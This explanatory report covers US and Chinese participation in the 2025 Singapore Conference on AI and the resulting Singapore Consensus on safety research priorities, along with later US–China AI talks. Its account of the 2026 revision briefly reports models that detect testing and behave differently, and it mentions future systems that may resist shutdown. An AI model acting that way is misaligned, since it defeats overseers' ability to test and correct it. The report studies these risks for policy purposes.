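# US and Chinese participation in the 2025 Singapore Conference on AI

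## The Singapore meeting and the claim that it bridged a US–China divide

The 2025 Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI 2025) was a one-day meeting about AI safety research, held on 26 April. This research is technical work on testing AI systems for dangers, building them to behave as intended, and keeping them under human control after release. More than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 11 countries attended, including the United States and China. On 8 May, Singapore published the text they had worked on, the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities.

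The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes Singapore's digital industries, organised the meeting, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025* page. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information supported it. The meeting was both the second Singapore Conference on AI, after one in December 2023, and the first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. A second Exchange (ISE 2026) followed on 17–19 May 2026, according to IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange* (2026).

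This list of research topics matters to people outside the field because Americans and Chinese worked on it together while their governments were competing over AI. How much their cooperation shows depends on who they were, how much they had to give up to agree, and whether they agreed already. Some of them had been signing joint statements since October 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists.

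### The rivalry in early 2025

Since October 2022 the US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek nevertheless released R1, a model that came close to the best American systems of the time and that anyone could download. In its summary of a later international report on AI risk, China Daily listed R1 among the Chinese models that had narrowed the gap with the leading closed models, in some cases to less than a year.

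On 25 April, the day before the Singapore meeting, the Politburo, made up of the Chinese Communist Party's 24 top officials, held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi Jinping called there for a competitive edge in AI and self-reliance in advanced chips, the newsletter AI Safety in China reported. In the same speech he spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems, and for countries to align their governance rules and technical standards more closely. A Chinese researcher who went to Singapore to talk about AI safety was therefore acting consistently with Beijing's official position, which already combined competition with concern about risks.

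In February 2025, France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, which ended with a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed it, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS. China signed, but the US and the UK did not. The German broadcaster DW (2025) reported that US Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit of "excessive regulation". Chinese state broadcaster CGTN put the US and UK refusal in a headline, *Why won't U.S., UK sign AI pact despite criticism* (2025).

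The split in Paris is limited evidence of a US–China divide. China signed the summit statement and the US did not, but Britain also refused, and CSIS noted that the US and Britain had very different reasons. The statement was also broad and political, so a government could refuse to sign it and still think that somebody should work out how to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

### What Singapore wanted

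Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, opened the conference. Her speech, which her ministry published as Teo (2025), *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, is the best evidence of the hosts' aims. She did not mention a rivalry between the US and China, and referred to each country only once. She said Singapore had worked with the US to align approaches to AI governance, and had made AI safety a focus of its digital policy dialogue with China the year before.

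She argued that Singapore, as a small state, may not make the most advanced chips or models but can prepare and contribute something useful. Citizens everywhere, she said, will be "at the receiving end" of AI without much say over who shapes it. She wanted to close a gap between researchers and officials, because important safety research often fails to reach the policy discussions that need it. She asked the participants to write a roadmap for global safety research and hoped it would feed into a roundtable of digital ministers a month later. MDDI's *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* records that the roundtable's participants acknowledged the Consensus as an important document for future conversations.

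Singapore also had commercial reasons, which Teo openly described at the 2026 meeting. In Teo (2026), *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, she said that Singapore could not outspend the biggest spenders on AI and would compete on trust instead, with safety as "a vital aspect of our value proposition". She also worried about depending on AI systems that Singapore does not control and cannot fully inspect, supplied by a few companies and countries. That gives Singapore good reason to maintain relations with every supplier. Damazo-Santos (2025), *In Singapore, AI safety was never off the table*, described the country as having "quietly positioned itself as a neutral hub" for work on AI safety.

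The timing of SCAI 2025 helped attendance. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, was in Singapore that week with some 8,500 participants. As far as Teo knew, it was the first time ICLR had been held in Asia. Singapore organised an AI research week around it and held SCAI 2025 on the Saturday. Concordia AI, the Chinese safety organisation behind AI Safety in China, also used the week to co-host a briefing for Singaporean officials, gather 25 to 30 experts for a workshop on AI deception and loss of control, and hold a social evening for more than 130 people. Many of the foreigners at SCAI 2025 would probably have been in town anyway and needed only one extra day to attend, so the turnout is only weak evidence of how much either side wanted to cooperate.

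Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped to plan the meeting, described its purpose more pointedly. He told Euronews that Paris had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety" and that Singapore's government "was clever to say yes, there is an agreement", as Davies reported in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*. The organisers' paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, similarly "aims to demonstrate substantial consensus" on important areas of research. That aim is a reason for a little caution, because people who call a meeting to demonstrate agreement will choose questions on which agreement is likely, and may well choose the guests that way too.

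### From draft to publication

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that an Expert Planning Committee of eight researchers wrote a consultation draft before the meeting. Three worked at American universities (Tegmark, plus Dawn Song and Stuart Russell of Berkeley) and two at Tsinghua University in Beijing (Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin). The others were Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj from the Mila institute in Montreal and Luke Ong from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

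The Singapore Consensus builds mainly on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by Bengio and backed by 33 governments. It also draws on about a dozen existing research agendas, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI safety institute (a state-backed body that tests advanced models) and the American standards agency NIST.

The committee then sent the draft to all participants for comment. On the day, they heard a keynote from Bengio and held three sessions, on developing safe systems, assessing risk, and controlling AI after release, which are also the three parts of the published text. The timetable in Singapore Conference on AI's *Programme for SCAI 2025* (2025) dates from 24 April, so this structure was set before the meeting. The three sessions and an hour in smaller groups came to five hours of discussion. That is not much time for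 more than 100 people to discuss a technical document covering the whole field, so the written comments probably contributed a good deal to the text.

The drafters then revised the text several times in response to written and in-person feedback. It was published on 8 May, twelve days after the meeting, according to Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The hosts called the text a "living document" and continued to invite comments.

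Having one's name on the Singapore Consensus means less than having signed it would. Song and colleagues describe comments and revisions, but no vote and no signing. They list the conference participants who "contributed to this Singapore Consensus process", and they note that contributors gave their views as individuals and not for their employers. They also say they tried to be inclusive towards suggestions for research topics, which makes consensus easier to reach than ranking the topics would have. If one participant wants to add research on auditing and another wants research on monitoring, both topics can be included without either participant conceding anything. The drafters left out policy research, and with it most of what governments had argued over in Paris.

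The agreement is still real, though it required little of the participants. More than 100 people with quite different employers saw a draft, had a chance to object, and left their names on the result.

### The claim

Euronews presented the Singapore meeting as a follow-up to the one in Paris. Davies wrote that the document came out "as the geopolitical race for AI intensifies" and quoted Xue Lan, who also began with the world's fragmentation and called the synthesis "a promising sign that the global community is coming together" around a safer future for AI. Tegmark said AI companies had sent people to Singapore because they wanted to share their safety concerns, which they could do without sharing their "secret sauce". He said rival governments were in a similar position because they "don't want nuclear blow-ups in opposing countries".

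Tegmark's comparison is a reasonable argument for cooperation. An accident with a powerful technology can hurt people outside the country that caused it, so each rival gains if the other is careful. Competitors can therefore share some safety knowledge without either losing its lead. Song and colleagues make the same case with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety information and standards. They call such research an "area of mutual interest", meaning work that rivals would find it in their own interest to share. This is a reason to think the US and China should be able to agree on some things, but it is not evidence that they did so in April 2025. Tegmark had also helped write the document he was praising to Euronews.

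Some of the coverage presented the Consensus as a bridge across the US–China divide. This could mean that scientists from both countries, speaking for themselves, found a set of research problems that they all considered worthwhile. A more ambitious reading is that the two countries are closer on AI safety than their governments' behaviour suggests, and that the Consensus is a first piece of cooperation between them. Xue's statement fits the modest reading. Tegmark's remarks are closer to the ambitious one, as is Davies's report that "leaders from 11 countries" attended, though the attendees were mostly researchers, with some company staff and civil servants.

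Two errors in the Euronews article make the Chinese side sound more committed than it was. The first is in a pull quote about rival governments and nuclear blow-ups, which the page attributes to Xue. The body of the article attributes the remark to Tegmark, and the context leaves little doubt that this is correct. Tegmark is an MIT professor who has campaigned on AI risk for years, so the remark is unsurprising from him. But Xue chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *Lan XUE* (2025), and it would have been a small piece of news about thinking in Beijing if he had publicly said that rival governments share an interest in each other's safety.

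The other slip is that Davies calls Xue "Dean of Tsinghua University", which suggests that he runs the university. Xue was dean of Schwarzman College, one of Tsinghua's colleges, according to both the conference's biography and the Internet Governance Forum's *Mr. Lan Xue*.

Other accounts said little about the US and China. The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* (2025) treated the document as a call for more oversight of AI. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, published on an OECD site, IMDA officials presented the document as a shared research agenda and spent much of the article on what it could do for Southeast Asia.

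The meeting seems to have attracted little press attention in China. The clearest Chinese account is in English, from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), whose fellow Dong Ting sat on the risk assessment panel. CISS's *DONG Ting Attends 2025 Singapore Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes "a multilateral international conference" and lists China seventh of nine countries, between Italy and Japan. Its details differ slightly from the organisers' (two days instead of one, nearly 100 people, over a dozen countries), and it does not mention bridging a divide with the US.

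That September, less than five months after sitting on a panel in Singapore, the Chinese participant Dong published *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* as an opinion article in China Daily. Dong (2025) argued that experts all over the world recognise the risks of AI and call for cooperation, but that their agreement has so far done little to change how governments behave, and competition between countries has not noticeably eased. One reason may be that countries and companies also compete over the definition of AI risk, each promoting the account of the dangers that suits them. Dong did not think this hopeless, and saw the contest as a necessary way of learning about an uncertain technology.

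## Who took part from the United States and China

Fifteen of the contributors to the 2025 Consensus worked at Chinese institutions. Eight were at Tsinghua University, two each at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, and one at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research centre. The American group was larger and worked at a wider range of organisations.

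The count goes by employer, so a contributor counts as Chinese if the institution beside their name is based in mainland China, whatever their nationality. A few cases depend on this rule. Hongjiang Zhang was BAAI's founding chairman, but he is not one of the fifteen because Singapore Conference on AI (2025) lists him as chairman of WIZ.AI, a Singaporean company, and chief adviser to the One North Foundation. Concordia AI's two contributors are counted because the organisation works from Beijing and the organisers placed it in China, as in Singapore Conference on AI's *Kwan Yee NG* (2025). The total would be sixteen with Zhang and thirteen without Concordia AI. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but is American-owned, and the organisers gave "US" as the country of at least two of its staff, including the engineer in Singapore Conference on AI's *Dennis DUAN* (2025).

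### American companies and Chinese professors

Davies reported that OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sent people to Singapore. Microsoft and xAI also sent people. Other American participants came from universities, including the American members of the Expert Planning Committee. Others came from non-profits, such as Rumman Chowdhury, the founder of Humane Intelligence, which had already run a safety-testing exercise with the Singapore government.

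No Chinese company that sells AI models, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent, appears among the 2025 contributors. BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory build large models, but they are research institutes and do not compete for customers as OpenAI does. This weakens Song and colleagues' comparison with Boeing and Airbus, because the American participants in April 2025 included people from AI companies, while the Chinese participants were mostly professors.

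Indifference to safety among Chinese companies is not a good enough explanation. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had signed a domestic set of safety commitments. Fewer had signed the international commitments that companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Zhipu was the first Chinese developer to do so, and two more joined later.

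The role of academics in Chinese policymaking may be another part of the explanation. They often bring policy ideas to the leadership, according to Singer and colleagues, and they also provide much of the country's international contact on AI risk. An organiser in Singapore looking for Chinese experts on the subject would have found professors first. The first conference, in 2023, showed the same pattern. Singapore Conference on AI's *Our brain trust of AI Experts* lists 42 people from that conference, of whom five were at Chinese institutions, none of them a commercial developer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each had somebody there.

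None of this shows whether Chinese companies stayed away by choice. A company would be missing from the list of contributors if it declined an invitation, never received one, or had an employee there who preferred to remain anonymous.

### Xue Lan and Dong Ting

Xue Lan, one of the two Tsinghua professors on the planning committee, is close to the Chinese government but is not a government official. He took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and taught in Washington before returning to China in 1996. He is still an adjunct at Carnegie Mellon and a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. His conference biography lists two national advisory roles besides his chairmanship of the expert committee on AI governance. He convenes a review committee for public administration under the State Council, China's cabinet, and sits on a national committee for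 strategic consultation. At Tsinghua he directs the Institute for AI International Governance, according to the Internet Governance Forum.

He had publicly expressed concern about dangerous AI well before the Singapore conference. He chaired the advisory body that in 2021 published ethical norms calling for AI to remain under human control. He later led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions on AI safety as a global public good, and he co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* warning of an "irreversible loss of human control". Singer and colleagues call him "an important external adviser to the powerful State Council". Someone in that position would probably not help draft a document that Beijing found objectionable. His name on the Consensus is therefore decent evidence that the Chinese government tolerated the exercise, but much weaker evidence that the government had asked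 for it or would act on the result.

His colleague on the committee, Zhang Ya-Qin, had been a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, on which the Consensus builds. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI had been on that report's writing team. Some of the Chinese contributors were continuing work they had begun with Western colleagues.

The fullest Chinese account of an ordinary participant's day concerns Dong Ting, the Tsinghua fellow who sat on the risk assessment panel. Dong works at the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads the center, which has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. According to CISS, Dong was invited to the conference, spoke on the panel and joined the discussion of the conference report. The drafters could still change the text at that point. But the account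 does not mention anything Dong proposed or any change that followed, and the Consensus does not credit specific passages to individual contributors, so it is unclear whether Dong influenced the text.

Seniority also varied widely. Singapore Conference on AI's *Xiaojian LI* (2025) identifies a Tsinghua contributor as a PhD candidate, who counts the same as Xue in the total of fifteen. Dennis Duan of Google DeepMind has a contributor's page on the conference website but is missing from the author list of the Singapore Conference on AI paper. That list begins with the planning committee, followed by Stephen Casper, Lee Wan Sie, Sören Mindermann and Vanessa Wilfred. These four are listed out of alphabetical order, probably because they did much of the writing and coordination, and none of them worked at a Chinese institution. Xue and Zhang, who helped shape the draft from the start, are the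 only Chinese participants whose influence on the 2025 text can reasonably be inferred from their roles.

### Whether the governments were there

WIRED reported that experts from the American and Chinese AI safety institutes took part, but the published lists give little support for this. If officials from both governments had discussed the same draft, the meeting would have been more than an unofficial dialogue, the usual name for talks between experts who do not negotiate for their governments.

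The Chinese half of the claim depends on what counts as China's AI safety institute. Since February 2025 that has been the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted at a side event of the Paris summit. Fu Ying presented it as China's equivalent of the British and American institutes. It is very different from the British institute, which began with an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 full-time staff, and which tests models itself. Four months after CnAISDA's launch, Singer and colleagues found that it had no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, and that its website was only in English. It is a network of existing institutions that mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. Its name also changes with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

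Xue Lan and Zeng Yi are among CnAISDA's leading figures. Zeng is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, a separate city-level body, according to Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*. Tsinghua, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which together employed eleven of the fifteen Chinese contributors, all belong to the network. It would therefore be accurate to say that experts from China's AI safety institute attended, although nobody on the list represented a Chinese ministry. Fu has said that CnAISDA has government support, but it remains unclear which part of the government supports it and how closely. Singer and colleagues suspect that Beijing backs it mainly to take part in global discussions.

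The US government's participation is harder to confirm. The United States had a safety institute inside the Commerce Department, but no contributor is listed under it or any other federal body. The only government employee in the American group worked for New York City. Singapore Conference on AI's *Jiahao CHEN* (2025) lists Chen as director of AI at the city's technology office. He had also attended the 2023 conference, when he ran his own consultancy, so the organisers probably invited him as an individual, not as a representative of the city.

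Singapore Conference on AI's *Freya HEMPLEMAN* (2025) gives a contributor's job at the UK AI Safety Institute. This suggests that the organisers would have labelled an American counterpart in the same way, although officials may often keep their affiliations off such lists. Someone from the American institute may still have come as an observer and asked not to be listed, and WIRED may have known of such a person. But Josephine Teo did not greet any American or Chinese official in her opening speech, though she thanked the planning committee by name.

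The American institute was also poorly placed to send anyone. President Trump had revoked the previous administration's main order on AI within hours of taking office in January, and the institute's founding director resigned soon afterwards. In June, weeks after the Singapore meeting, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept many of its functions. Members of Congress were proposing to restrict AI research with China, and an American official had little to gain that spring from appearing beside Chinese scientists in a document about safety.

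### BAAI and the Entity List

A month before the meeting, the US government added BAAI, one of the participating institutions, to the Entity List, its export blacklist. The Commerce Department announced 80 additions to the list on 25 March 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities*, 2025), and the formal notice published three days later includes BAAI (Federal Register, 2025). A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides on changes to the list. It can add an organisation by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

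The US government said it added BAAI to its Entity List because BAAI had acquired or tried to acquire American items "in support of China's military modernization" (quoted in Sinocism, 2025, a newsletter on Chinese politics). It said that BAAI and another company had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. BAAI called the decision wrong and without factual basis, and described itself as "a private non-profit scientific research institution" (ABC News, *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*). It also pointed to its openly available research and its part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*).

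That last point was fair, since BAAI's annual conference in June 2024 had hosted a panel of Chinese and Western experts on AI safety. Several Chinese speakers responded to remarks by Max Tegmark by welcoming the idea of a Chinese safety institute. But an organisation can run safety panels and also do work that has military uses, and the American decision concerned only the work with military uses.

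The listing means that suppliers need a licence to send BAAI goods, software or technology covered by American export rules. Americans can still discuss public documents with BAAI researchers, one of whom is among the contributors. But the listing may make American institutions more cautious about technical work with BAAI, such as testing models together, which is the kind of cooperation the Consensus recommends.

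The organisers called Hongjiang Zhang BAAI's chairman in 2023 but did not mention BAAI beside his name in 2025, probably because he had left the post rather than to avoid the problem of the listing. *Dr Zhang Hongjiang*, Asia Tech x Singapore's profile for an event in May 2024, ten months before the listing, already refers to his chairmanship in the past tense.

### The 2026 contributors

Twenty-two people at Chinese institutions contributed to the 2026 Consensus. This count uses the same rule and includes steering committee members, writers and secretariat staff. Most of the increase came from institutions other than Tsinghua.

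| Chinese institution | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | 8 | 3 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2 | 5 |
| Concordia AI | 2 | 4 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 2 | 0 |
| BAAI | 1 | 0 |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | 0 | 2 |
| Companies: Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI | 0 | 5 |
| Other universities and institutes | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **15** | **22** |

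Tsinghua's participation fell slightly less than the listed affiliations suggest, because Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who heads Tsinghua's college of AI, joined in 2026 under the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute's name. The US Entity List may not explain BAAI's disappearance, since Huawei has been on that list since 2019 and still sent someone.

The largest change is that the companies took part. Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei had one contributor each, while the big American-owned developers had six in total: two from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. DeepSeek was still absent, and xAI did not appear this time. The organisers had added a second report on managing the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and companies that sell agents had an obvious reason to join. The new companies may therefore have taken part as much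 because the agenda was more commercial as because their views on safety had changed.

About 30 contributors in 2026 were at American institutions, more than half of them non-profits. Seven, including Tegmark, were listed under the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The list over-represents Americans who already worry about these risks. Another contributor from an American institution, Karson Elmgren, had co-written the Carnegie study of CnAISDA, a sign of how few people work on AI safety across the two countries.

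Chinese participants also gained more senior roles. Americans had outnumbered Chinese on the 2025 planning committee, but five of the fourteen members of the 2026 steering committee worked at Chinese institutions and four at American ones. Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI was one of three lead writers, with Casper of Harvard and Mindermann of Cambridge. Lead writers choose the wording and decide which comments to accept, so his role is better evidence of influence on the text than a larger number of contributors would be.

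Official participation also grew, though not from the US government. The British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes had people on the 2026 list, as did the European Union's AI Office and India's technology ministry, but the American centre did not. China's closest equivalents to these official participants were the two researchers from CAICT, a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that tests AI models and belongs to CnAISDA.

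## What the text agreed on, and what followed from it

The 2025 Consensus is mostly a list of unsolved research problems in three areas. Risk assessment means finding out what an AI system can do and how much harm it might cause, for example by testing whether it helps people plan a biological attack. Development means deciding how a system should behave, building it to behave that way and checking the result. Control means monitoring a system after release and intervening when something goes wrong, including in future systems that may resist being switched off. Chinese and American engineers face nearly all of these problems in the same form, so the text mentions the rivalry between their countries in only a few places.

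### Areas of mutual interest

The rivalry matters most to the areas of mutual interest, which are research that rivals could share, as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. Knowing why a plane crashed gives neither company much advantage over the other, and Song and colleagues look for AI research that would likewise give rivals little advantage over each other.

Song and colleagues give several examples, including risk thresholds, the test results at which a developer should stop and act. If a model gives substantial help to people planning cyberattacks, that may be an unacceptable risk, and a developer loses little by telling competitors its threshold. A country that discovers that a new model could help criminals around the world may also want to warn other countries so that they can prepare. They also suggest sharing records of serious incidents and lessons about which safety procedures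 work. Their introduction adds certain verification mechanisms, which are technical ways to check a claim about an AI system without trusting its owner.

They are more cautious about how developers find dangerous abilities, writing that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model "could be sensitive to share". The comparison with aircraft is weaker here, because a good method of testing an AI model may also show how to get more capability out of it, while an accident report does not help anyone build a faster plane.

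### Which safety research rivals could share

Song and colleagues took much of this thinking from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), published in the same month as the meeting. Five of the paper's 22 authors, including Bengio, also contributed to the Consensus. None of the 22 worked at a Chinese institution, so the analysis of what rivals could share came from Western researchers. However, Xue and Zhang then helped to draft the Consensus, which relied on that analysis.

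Bucknall and colleagues begin with cases in which rivals cooperated on sensitive technology while limiting what they shared. In the early 1960s the US gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other's unarmed planes observe their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution.

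The authors then consider four ways in which cooperation on AI safety could go wrong:

- The research could make AI more powerful in general.
- It could help a rival to catch up.
- It could expose other secrets, since estimating the danger of AI cyberattacks may require detailed knowledge of a country's networks.
- A rival could use the joint work to do damage, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

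Bucknall and colleagues consider verification a fairly suitable area for cooperation between rivals. A method of proving how much computing power a company used to train a model does not improve the model, and it only has to confirm what the company has already declared. The main risks are that inspectors in a data centre may see more than they need to, and that a rival may build a flaw into the verification tools that lets it cheat later. The paper suggests developing the tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. It also favours work on shared protocols, such as safety frameworks for companies or a common definition of an AI incident, because writing down what is already widely known reveals little.

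They judged shared infrastructure and joint evaluations to be harder. Computers provided for safety research could also be used to train dangerous systems. Some evaluation methods also improve the model being tested. The paper's example is the instruction to "think step by step". Evaluators find it useful for measuring the best a model can do, and developers now build it into some reasoning models. Testing a model's hacking skills may also require sensitive information, which testing for biased answers usually does not.

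The Consensus cites Bucknall and colleagues when it lists risk evaluations among the promising areas for cooperation, but does not mention that their paper found evaluations to be one of the harder areas. Bucknall and colleagues did not tell rivals to avoid cooperating on evaluations altogether, and thought that some kinds carried little risk. But they studied only the risks of cooperation and left its benefits for later work, so the topics they found safest may not be the most useful.

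### What the participants did not have to agree on

The participants could accept the whole text while disagreeing about how dangerous AI is. Loss of control means an AI system operates outside human control, with no clear way of regaining it. Song and colleagues report a "lack of expert consensus" on how likely this is. Some experts think it implausible within the next several years, some think it likely, and others give it a modest probability but think the consequences serious enough to deserve attention. Song and colleagues treat this disagreement as a reason for more research, which people on every side can support.

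Song and colleagues were just as accommodating about definitions. They explain only how they themselves use terms such as "alignment", which researchers use in ways that are not all compatible, and they make "no claims whatsoever" that their definitions are better than others.

The text is also not binding. The contributors spoke for themselves, left out policy research, and did not set deadlines or promise to share anything. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties acknowledge a shared view or pursue the same goal separately, from collaboration, in which they work together. The American and British safety institutes collaborated when they tested models jointly. By this definition, the Consensus is coordination between US and Chinese researchers, though drafting it was a small collaboration.

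### How much the agreement is worth

Tegmark and Xue both presented the agreement as an achievement. The best evidence for this is that some of the research in it suits one country better than the other. Song and colleagues recommend work on tracking AI hardware, "both legal and illegal", at a time when the US was trying to keep advanced chips out of China. They also want better defences against unwanted distillation, which means training a model to imitate a competitor's. Such defences protect whoever is ahead, and in April 2025 that was mostly American companies. The text also covers hardware that could check whether countries are complying with international agreements.

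Xue and Zhang helped draft a text that contains all of this. If the two governments ever want to negotiate about verification, they will have a list of technical problems that experts from both countries already agree are worth solving. But including chip tracking as a research topic does not amount to accepting American export controls, which the text does not mention.

One reason for scepticism about the agreement is that American and Chinese scientists often work together anyway. They collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues, and since 2017 China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers. It is therefore not very surprising that some of them could agree on a list of open problems. The agreement also requires almost nothing of their countries, since no company has to delay a model and no government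 has to reveal a secret. Dong Ting complained months later that agreement among experts had done little to change how governments behave.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) partly concede this in their revision. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability before they will adopt the best practices. If they are right, agreeing on research topics does not solve the main problem. They also present it as an advantage that agreeing on priorities and sharing much of the resulting knowledge often serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost".

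Areas of mutual interest are, by design, things that rivals can share without giving up an advantage. The Consensus is therefore weak evidence that either country has become more willing to make sacrifices for safety. It may still be a sensible way to start, because countries that distrust each other are unlikely to begin with steps that require sacrifices.

Some people think that even this is too much, because safety research can help a rival. Bucknall and colleagues take this worry seriously, pointing out that training a model on human feedback, a standard safety technique, also improves its performance. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Bessent also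 supports talks with China about AI risks, so he evidently thinks some exchange is compatible with staying ahead.

Former officials argued the opposite in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, saying that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China would presumably learn similar things about the US, so this is only partly reassuring. Bucknall and colleagues argue more convincingly that the danger depends on the topic. For example, two rivals can agree on what counts as an AI incident without showing each other how they test a model's ability to hack.

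### The roundtable and the 2026 revision

Ministers and senior officials discussed the Consensus at a closed-door roundtable in Singapore on 28 May 2025. MDDI reported that they came from "18 countries and international organisations" but did not name any, so its summary does not show whether the US or China attended. Technical experts presented the three research areas. The officials discussed incident reporting, among other topics, and stressed the need for joint research by industry and universities with government support. They also spoke of "a coalition of the willing", a less ambitious idea than including every major power. Josephine Teo chaired the meeting and released the summary, so its praise for the Consensus is partly the host's account of how its own document was received.

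The revised Consensus appeared in July 2026, two months after ISE 2026. It still left out policy research, but it added a note that sorts the research topics by problems officials deal with, such as child safety and biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues had concluded from the growing number of incidents that prevention was not enough, so they made societal resilience a fourth area. This area covers preparation for attacks and failures that developers fail to prevent, for example by patching vulnerable software faster.

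Concern about control had also grown. In 2025 Song and colleagues had written that AI systems were not yet capable enough for a loss of control to occur. A year later, Bengio and colleagues described behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical problem for safety testing. Some models had begun to detect when they were being tested and to behave differently, which makes good test results harder to trust.

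For the US and China, the most important addition may be the greater emphasis on open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's R1, which anyone can download and modify. Bengio and colleagues estimate that such models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and note that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. They want developers to test, before release, what a model could do if someone retrained it to cause harm. Following that advice could delay or prevent releases by Chinese companies that publish their models. Staff from Alibaba and other Chinese companies contributed to the report, though again only as individuals.

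The second report, on AI agents, sets out ten principles for managing their risks, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. For each principle, it describes relevant rules or guidance from places including the US and China. This is closer to the shared protocols that Bucknall and colleagues recommended than anything in the 2025 text is.

In the revision, Bengio and colleagues also appealed directly to the leaders of the major AI countries and companies, who were due to meet in 2026. They wrote that "it is in their interest to agree on information sharing and research collaboration", with an exception for sensitive intellectual property. They changed the definition of an area of mutual interest from information that developers would gain by sharing to information that carries little risk for those who collaborate on it. The new definition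 is easier to meet, since a project can carry little risk without giving anyone much reason to pursue it. In the executive summary, they expressed hope for more collaboration but did not name any joint US–Chinese project that grew out of the first Consensus.

### Official talks between the US and China

The two governments have also discussed AI risks directly. They met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chow reported that the two countries agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. The first of these talks took place in the US that September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

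During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to hold the next round in November and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their official announcements, which are almost identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, after President Trump's preferred term for AI.

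Bessent explained the American plans on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, also according to that report. A week after Bessent's speech, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

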